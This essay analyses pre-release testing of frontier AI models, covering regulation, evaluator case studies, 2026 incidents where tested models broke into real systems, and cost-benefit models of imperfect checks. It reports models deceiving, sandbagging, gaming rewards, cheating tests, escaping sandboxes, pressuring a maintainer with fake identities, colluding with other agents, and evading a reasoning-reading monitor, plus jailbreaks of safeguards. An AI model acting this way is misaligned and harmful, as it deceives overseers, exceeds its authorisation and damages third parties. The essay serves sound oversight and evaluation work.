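Testing before release matters because a government can fine a developer afterwards, but it cannot undo a successful attack or recover downloaded weights. Carvao (2026) argues in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the strongest argument for early testing is that nobody benefits from discovering a dangerous cyber ability only after launch. Companies also benefit if testers find flaws while the companies can still repair them, and CAISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI had already led to some repairs.

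A law could guarantee outside testers time, access and a written response to their findings while leaving the release decision with the company. The case for compulsory testing is stronger than the case for compulsory government approval because testers can produce useful information even when nobody agrees on how much risk is acceptable.

### The case against, and how much of it a good law could answer

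The most common objection is delay. Daniel Castro, who leads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepted reviews of a few days or weeks but feared a bloated bureaucracy.

METR estimated in January 2026 that the time horizon of the best models doubles every 131 days. At that rate, it would grow by roughly 8% in 14 days, 17% in 30 days and 61% in 90 days. A 90-day review that delayed the launch by its full length would leave the public with noticeably weaker models than the company already had. The gap would be much smaller with a 30-day review, part of which could overlap with the developer's own testing. Delays would also make people defending computers against attack wait longer for better tools, although early access would help.

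A team of lawyers and safety staff is a minor expense for Google but could be a large one for a company with 50 employees. The three state laws mostly avoid this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for large developers. But a small company could also make a dangerous model, as California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53. A better law would base the amount of testing mainly on what the model can do and provide public money to help small companies pay for it.

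A rule that leaves out small companies can also hurt them. Nolan reported that open-weight developers feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. Any review should therefore be open to every developer with a sufficiently capable model, and developers should not use a pass as a marketing label.

The shortage of testers is harder to solve with careful wording. If several countries and states require outside checks at once, developers will compete for the same few people. Auditors could charge more, rush their work or hire staff who have never tested a frontier model. An organisation that helped test a model would be a poor choice to audit that testing, so some of the best evaluators would be unavailable for some audits. Illinois has delayed its audit, and the EU has an exception for developers that cannot find evaluators. Both approaches are better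 than ignoring the shortage, though a delay helps only if someone trains and funds more testers in the meantime.

The risk of political misuse is a serious objection to giving the government control over releases. Carvao compares the American reviews with China's rules, which require security assessments for public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Unlike the American proposals, China's system combines safety with censorship. But officials who can hold back a model for a vague national security reason could use that power against a company they dislike. Carvao wants Congress to define which models and risks a review covers, set time limits, protect trade secrets and require some public reporting.

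On balance, a compulsory test for a small group of highly capable models seems justified, provided that the law limits how long the government can take. The EU's rule is a good starting point because it makes outside testing the default and requires a developer to justify an exception, though it would be better if that justification were public. A power to block a release needs stronger safeguards, including a high standard of evidence and a quick appeal.

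American legislators have considered both weaker and stronger options. A bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 would write existing programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

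In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the November midterm elections, Smith (2026) thought a federal standard and tougher oversight were possible but did not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws. If Congress did override state laws in 2027 without requiring audits of its own, it could cancel Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit began.

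## What the checks have found, changed, missed and damaged

Even when a law requires a check, the check's effect depends on what testers find and how the developer responds. The public cases since 2025 include quick repairs, delayed releases and serious problems that the checks missed. In 2026, some tests also caused damage when the models being tested broke into the systems of unrelated companies.

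### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo found more strategic deception in it than in any other frontier model it had studied. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quoted some of Apollo's examples. The model had fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware.

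Apollo objected to how often this version of the model schemed when deception was useful, though it did not believe the version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* quotes Anthropic's reply that its own staff had already seen much the same behaviour. Anthropic put most of it down to the model being too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, a flaw it had not yet fixed in that version.

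Anthropic released a later version in May 2025 and included Apollo's advice in the system card. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that Anthropic did not bring Apollo back to test the final model. The complaint is fair, because a second round could have shown whether the fix changed the results of Apollo's own tests. Without it, readers had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account. Apollo's work probably changed the system card more than the model, since insiders already knew about the flaw.

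### Repairs to OpenAI's products

The clearest case of outsiders finding something a developer had missed came in July 2025, when US CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

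CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product, but it found the flaws in the version OpenAI had already released, so users were exposed until the repair.

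In May 2025, UK AISI began looking for ways around the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its policies or how it trained its filters.

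The two sides met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI is the main source for this account and had an interest in making the partnership look useful. NIST (2025) also credited CAISI's work with concrete improvements, but referred readers to the companies' own posts for the details.

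The same process worked less well for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in only six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking how well the final version worked. As a result, the evaluation lacked the most useful part of the 2025 work, a second attack on the repaired system.

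### An argument that METR did not accept

METR rejected Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research too late to affect a release. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the argument covered, came out on 5 February, and METR published its review on 8 May.

Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and METR had previously found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how AI could greatly speed up research well before it automated the whole job.

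METR wrote that if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's risk report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR still found the report's support for the conclusion inadequate in its second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

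This check was useful even though it did not change the conclusion. A company that gets the right answer from a bad survey may reuse the survey for its next model and get a wrong one.

### Releases that developers held back or narrowed

Developers' own tests seem to have had more influence on releases than outside evaluations. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Buntz, 2026, *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*). Anthropic published a 245-page system card for the model, but even the European Commission met the company at least three times without getting access.

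Anthropic's staff had already intervened during training. In February they noticed that the model was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Outsiders who see only a finished model could not catch this.

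Holding back Mythos Preview gave defenders some time, but perhaps not much. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, with safeguards against misuse. It scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83% for Mythos Preview, though the comparison is rough because the companies ran their tests separately. Holding back a model can lose much of its effect when a competitor releases one of similar ability.

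After several days of internal tests and expert assessments of Astra, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and it told Axios the next day (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, so the outside tests would come after insiders had already given a warning.

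In further tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI classified the model as Critical.

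OpenAI nevertheless considered its safeguards good enough for release. It planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first, then to more people working on defence (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring would have to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

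The check clearly changed how OpenAI handled Astra, but it was not the only reason for the slowdown. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but it named both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for urgency. It had also stopped some research immediately after the break-in. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

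At the end of September, OpenAI shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

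Researchers who commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight so that people outside the company could see how it made the decision. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily remove the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

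### What the checks missed

On 25 April 2025, despite an early warning, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found the new version far too flattering and too quick to agree with them, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

Some of the company's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it scored well on the standard tests and the people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI later explained that none of its pre-release tests had specifically measured flattery. The testers' vague impression was therefore the best evidence of the problem, but the company gave more weight to precise measurements of other things.

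Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Mythos 5. It trained two versions and gave only one of them tasks that it could not legitimately complete, rewarding it for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the other version because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and Anthropic chose it for release.

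Anthropic now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model attacking real systems during cyber tests. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

Anthropic then built such an exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. These figures probably exaggerate how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because the software running the exercise was meant to provoke them, and in every harmful run the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. But the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is large, and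 the earlier audits had not shown it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in was less surprising. METR had caught the model cheating in its June tests, and a month later Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. But METR could not have known from its tasks how far the model would go to cheat.

After the break-in, OpenAI made honeypots from the hardest tasks in that test. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of the runs that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. The result for Astra is encouraging, but the test was designed around an incident that had already happened.

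Short audits are especially likely to miss this kind of misbehaviour, which sometimes appears only after an agent has worked on a hard task for a long time. The runs that Anthropic investigated each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic is now adapting its audits to include runs of thousands of steps, impossible tasks and several agents working together.

### Tests that reached real systems

The incidents below became public between July and September 2026. In each, a model went beyond its test and acted on other people's systems. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in exercises that the same outside partner built.

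| Made public | Test | Model | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's internal cyber test | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype | Broke out of isolation and stole test answers from Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic's cyber test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target |
| 30 July | Anthropic's cyber test | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed |
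| 30 July | Anthropic's cyber test | Internal research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| Early August | Outside company's test for Meta | Model in development | Hacked an outside system |
| 4 August | UK AISI's cyber test | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet |
| 4 August | Irregular's cyber test | OpenAI models | Broke into a website that had the same name as a fictional target |
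| September | Anthropic's cyber test | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

The Hugging Face case is the only one in which the models had to break out of a test environment that was working as intended. OpenAI had switched off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the environment gave them no direct internet access. The models found an unknown flaw in a piece of supporting software, got online and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers. OpenAI (2026) says its own security team noticed the unusual activity. Hugging Face's team had stopped the attack and begun investigating by the time the two companies made contact.

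OpenAI shut down the prototype, reported the flaw to the software's maker and let METR and Redwood Research investigate from inside the company. OpenAI also found that the models had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on other services. The incident shows that switching off safeguards is dangerous even for a company with a large security team, but it is not evidence that outside evaluators are careless, because the test was internal.

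Irregular's environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error left it connected. The models were looking for a fictional company and found a real website with the same name. OpenAI (2026) says a model exploited a basic weakness on the site, then found and used login details for it. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way in August.

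Irregular had also built the exercises in which Anthropic's models attacked real companies, and it told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers in the same environment. When most developers rely on the same few evaluators, one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers' models. Meta's incident also resulted from an outside testing company's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

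UK AISI had connected its test to the internet on purpose. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so a model that can't do so might seem less dangerous than it is. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that seven models made 122 attempts at an exercise in late July, and that in ten of those attempts an agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

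In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. That person refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

The Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting harm. But it admitted that the agent had come close to causing harm in several cases, and that vigilant people had stopped it when no technical barrier would have.

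Some people mocked the Institute for allowing internet access, especially so soon after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Others doubted that a model should be called "rogue" for hacking when hacking is its task. The first criticism is stronger because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in four days before the Institute's runs started, which was reason enough to monitor the runs live. The second leaves out that the Institute had told the agents which networks to attack, and that the exercise didn't require them to deceive a stranger.

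### Bad set-ups or bad behaviour

Evaluators and developers first had to decide how much the tests were to blame. The Institute found several faults in its own tests. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution. The instructions also did not specify how the agents could use the internet, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. But the agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

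In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude had arguably been reasonable to treat the real systems it found as part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and had been reckless about the possible harm.

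The main evidence for this came from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with altered clues. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the clues were unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same clues without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When the researchers added signs that it lacked permission, it attacked much less often.

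Anthropic's second explanation is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as on what the models wrote. It also affects what evaluators should do, since closing the internet connection would not have been enough. When Anthropic tested its models outside cybersecurity, in simulated software and data tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment about 60% of the time.

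In a later risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk and cited these incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said the change reflected uncertainty and that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

### New rules for evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. Before it resumed them, it asked every organisation that tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

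- Tests run in a secure environment with no internet access unless Anthropic and the evaluator have agreed on an exception. The evaluator checks the isolation before every test.
- Before the real test, the evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision.
- Somebody confirms that the model can solve each task by permitted means.
- The prompt says which targets and actions are allowed. It gives instructions ("do not access the internet") in place of claims that may turn out to be false ("you have no internet access").
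- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, alerts a person if the model leaves the agreed scope, and ends the run.

UK AISI adopted similar rules for its own work. Its staff used to allow internet access by default in this kind of test, but now have to justify it each time. They are also adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. UK AISI began searching its past tests for similar behaviour and planned to have METR review the incident.

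OpenAI promised in August to review how it works with outside testers, including how both sides agree on a test's scope, handle login details, report incidents and decide when to stop. It also planned to give testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. For its own tests, it now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, an increase that a small evaluator would find hard to afford.

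Live monitoring is the most important of these changes, since several incidents lasted for hours or days without anyone noticing. But monitors can fail. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor designed to catch sabotage and reckless actions after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The blocking monitors that the company built after the incidents caught the behaviour reliably. Evaluators should probably use one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that does not.

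The rules also make some tests less informative. A low score is harder to interpret when the model could not go online. And if every task has a permitted solution, evaluators will not learn what the model does when there isn't one, the situation in which Mythos 5 behaved worst. They can study that separately in a simulated internet, as Anthropic did, although a model may recognise the simulation. Realistic tests with live internet access should therefore still be allowed, but only for evaluators who can stop a run within seconds.

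### What the record can prove

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that outsiders can find a dangerous flaw that the developer has missed. The record does not show that outsiders can stop a release. As far as the public can tell, Anthropic and OpenAI held back or restricted Mythos Preview, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of their own tests. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 came closest to stopping a release, but it concerned a version that insiders already knew was flawed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested two delays, but the reasons are not public.

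Developers also choose most of the cases that the public hears about. A delayed release makes a developer look careful, and a quick repair makes its partnership with a government look worthwhile. A warning that a developer ignored is much less likely to become public. Counting the successes in public reports would therefore make developers seem to respond better to bad news than they do.

Companies disclosed the incidents of 2026 even though they were embarrassing, but luck played a large part in how they came to light. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it before OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had attacked, and neither had noticed. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the fourth incident, which staff found while collecting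 records for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Its count is therefore fairly reliable, at least for incidents that such a search can detect. Readers cannot have the same confidence about a developer that has not searched its records.

Nobody knows what would have happened without a check. If OpenAI had released Astra without extra safeguards, criminals might have used it for a major attack, or the existing filters might have stopped them. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it bases this on its own tests after the event.

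A lack of disasters doesn't prove that the risk is low or that the checks work. Suppose developers had released 50 frontier models after some kind of danger check and none had caused a catastrophe. By the formula that applies to a model's failed attempts at a task, the chance of a catastrophe could still be as high as about 6% per release (3 ÷ 50). Even if the true chance were close to zero, the models might have been harmless without the checks.

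Evaluators sometimes still have to count a lack of major incidents in public use as evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable to consider, but an early version of the model had broken into real systems during a test in January, and Anthropic did not discover this until August.

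A public register of outside checks would make the record more reliable. Developers would list each check when it began, along with the evaluator, the subject and the expected report date, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. The details could remain secret, but people would see when a check had ended without a published result and could ask why.

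## Whether an imperfect check is better than none

Nobody can tell from the public record how many disasters danger checks have prevented, so people who defend or attack the checks have to reason about what an unreliable one is likely to do.

Supporters argue that a check can be worth running even if it often misses dangerous models. It lowers expected harm as long as it catches some of them and developers act on the results. Testing today's models also gives evaluators practice at writing tests and negotiating contracts before a far more dangerous model arrives. Published results leave a record of what a developer knew before it released a model. And lawmakers can more easily require a test that already exists.

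### Where the argument comes from

Much of this reasoning goes back to ARC Evals, the team that tested GPT-4 and later became METR. In 2023 the team wrote on its website that its methods had "a long way to go" before they could give acceptable assurance about powerful systems. It hoped that voluntary standards would at least make it harder for companies to move ahead casually with dangerous models.

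Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, took a similar view in an online discussion of the GPT-4 tests. He did not think the tests yet gave convincing evidence about dangerous abilities, perhaps mainly because the team had not fine-tuned the model, and he preferred to see them as practice. He also thought people were much more likely to be harmed by underestimating a model than by an accident during testing. That last view was reasonable in 2023 but is less obvious since the break-ins of 2026.

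Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained the wider plan in a talk that year, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023). She reasoned that a company would probably build a catastrophic model either because it wrongly thought the model was safe or because it expected a competitor to do something equally dangerous. A good test would correct the mistake and give competitors something specific to agree on, such as adding certain protections once a model could copy itself to new machines. A company that trusted the agreement would have less reason to rush.

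Barnes hoped this would gain about a year at a time when models were already very capable and could help with safety research. The tests could be expensive, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford to spend a few percent of that checking whether it is dangerous. Barnes wanted to write good standards before governments got heavily involved, persuade friendly companies to adopt them, and then ask lawmakers to make them compulsory.

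In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes described an ideal system of perfect tests that everyone had to obey, then dismissed it as "too much of a wishful answer". Three months later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presented companies' voluntary safety frameworks as a testbed for future rules. Companies can change a policy faster than a legislature can change a law, so they could find out which tests work, and governments could later hire the people who had run them. A policy that halts development only when tests find danger might also win support from both people who expect danger and people who don't.

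METR argues that an imperfect check is better than none. Its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had limits, but METR called the work "an excellent step forward" because it let both sides try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. After studying four companies that spring, METR also recommended periodic outside assessments of internal AI use across the industry. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* presents the four-company study as a good model for what Congress should require.

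The claim about practice has held up fairly well. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, and it is hard to imagine the company giving strangers that access. Whether the checks also reduce harm depends on how often they are right and what people do with the results.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A check catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would on average look like this:

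| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 2.3%. Of the 125 flagged models, 30 are dangerous, so a flag raises that probability to 24%. Most flagged models are safe, so a flag is a better reason for a longer investigation than for an immediate ban.

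A check is informative only if it flags dangerous models more often than safe ones. If it flagged 10% of both, a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous would still have a 5% chance after passing. This is one way to understand a complaint from AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* compares much work on evaluations to the reasoning "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." Ngo wants tests to measure something that researchers can study rigorously. A model's effect on science or the economy usually fails this requirement, because it depends on the rest of the world as well as on the model.

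Even an informative check may cost more than it saves. It pays if

p × s × H > (1 − p) × f × D + C

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models the check catches, and f is the share of safe models it wrongly flags. H is the harm averted by catching one dangerous model, D is the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and C is the cost of the test. The left side is the expected harm averted, and the right side is the expected cost of needless delay plus the cost of testing.

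Suppose a needless delay costs $100 million and the test costs $5 million. With the probabilities above, the right side is $9.5 million plus $5 million, or $14.5 million, so the check is worth running if catching a dangerous model averts more than about $483 million of harm. California's law treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If catching a dangerous model averts $1 billion of harm, the check averts an expected $30 million per model tested, about twice its expected cost.

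This result depends on how likely a model is to be dangerous before it is checked. If only 1% of models were dangerous, the check would have to avert about $2.5 billion of harm per dangerous model to pay for itself. So someone who thinks current models are almost certainly harmless can reasonably oppose an expensive check that someone more worried supports, even if they agree on how accurate it is.

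A check just before release may also come too late to prevent some of the harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, no longer considers public release the important barrier to harm, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). If half of the harm in the example happened earlier, during training or internal use, a check just before release could avert only $15 million, barely more than its cost. In the 2023 interview, Barnes had already recommended testing before a company builds a much larger model as well as before it releases one. The objection is therefore a better argument for testing earlier than for not testing at all.

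Testing is also becoming more expensive. Axios reported that a company had asked the evaluator EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a benchmark with 50 flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million before anyone had tested a model. That is modest compared with the harm in the example, but a lot for a small nonprofit.

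### When a pass makes things worse

So far the example assumes that a missed danger does the same harm as it would have without a check. But people might relax after a model passes. A developer might remove a usage limit or publish the weights, customers might connect the model to more important systems, and defenders might put off their preparations.

Suppose a check catches a share s of dangerous models, and developers stop every one it catches. The models it misses each do k times as much harm as they would have without the check, because people are less careful. Total harm is then (1 − s) × k times what it would have been otherwise, so the check increases harm if k is greater than 1/(1 − s).

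If a check catches 60% of dangerous models, its benefit is canceled when the harm from missed dangers rises to 2.5 times what it would have been without the check. If it catches 20%, the limit is 1.25 times, so a 25% increase in that harm would cancel the benefit. A weak check can therefore do more harm than good much more easily.

The limit is lower still if developers ignore some of the flags. If they act on only a share a of them, the check does net harm once k exceeds

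(1 − s × (1 − a)) / (1 − s)

This assumes that people are no less careful with a flagged model, so if a developer releases it anyway, it does only the normal amount of harm.

| Dangerous models caught | Limit on k if developers act on all flags | Limit if they act on half | Limit if they act on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The last column shows that if nobody acts on the flags, the check prevents nothing, however accurate it is. Any false comfort it creates then makes it worse than no check.

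These limits leave out the costs of testing and delay. With those costs included at the dollar figures above, and $1 billion of harm from each dangerous model, the limit for the 60% check falls from 2.5 to about 1.8.

Nobody knows what k is for AI. A careful reader of the example would relax only a little after a pass, because the model is still almost half as likely to be dangerous as before. Someone who hears "outside experts tested it" and concludes that the model is safe might relax far more. So k depends partly on how evaluators and developers describe a result, which they can change much faster than they can improve the tests.

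### Models that hide the worst dangers

A check that catches 60% of dangerous models may avert much less than 60% of the harm, because the models it misses may be the most dangerous ones. Those models may also be the best at recognising a test and hiding what they can do, which is known as sandbagging.

Suppose that 40 of the 50 dangerous models in the example would each do one unit of harm, and that the check catches 28 of them. The other 10 are better at deception and would each do ten units of harm, and the check catches only two. The check still catches 30 of the 50 models, or 60%, but it averts only 48 of the 140 units of harm, or 34%. The limit on k falls from 2.5 to about 1.5.

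Even an accurate published catch rate could therefore make people overconfident. Evaluators would also struggle to measure the rate for deceptive models, because they would not know about the ones that had fooled them.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes an early example of a model reasoning about a test. Claude 3.7 recognised that it was being tested, considered that the real test might be whether it followed instructions regardless of the stated consequences, and submitted the correct answers. It apparently did not realise that anyone would read this reasoning, but a later model might. According to the paper, strategic behaviour could undermine safety cases that depend on test results.

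In the 2023 talk, Barnes suggested a partial solution, which was to train the model to do well on the task and see whether it improves. To keep underperforming, the model would have to manipulate its own training, and Barnes thought only a superintelligent model could do this. The method is promising, but outside evaluators need fine-tuning access to use it, and they often don't get it.

By 2025 Barnes was also less confident that a model would need to be extremely intelligent to do elaborate reasoning without writing it down, and told 80,000 Hours that this might be ceasing to be true. If so, reading the chain of thought will catch fewer of the models that evaluators most want to catch.

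*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) goes further and argues that no evaluation based on current methods can rule out a dangerous ability or reliably predict what future models will be able to do. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They still consider evaluations an important tool, especially for some kinds of misuse.

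Their argument limits what a pass can mean, but the check still has some value as long as developers act on flags and do not relax much after a pass.

METR thinks hidden misbehaviour has to be addressed partly outside model testing. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrote that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether training has merely taught a model to avoid detection, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a method for analysing a developer's internal incidents and assessing whether the developer's training may be suppressing evidence of something worse. A model has less opportunity to prepare for this check because the evidence comes from months of ordinary work as well as tests.

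### What a second evaluator adds

Adding a second evaluator can also increase the share of dangerous models caught. If each evaluator catches 60% and their mistakes are independent, both miss a dangerous model 40% × 40% = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%. The limit on k then rises from 2.5 to 6.25.

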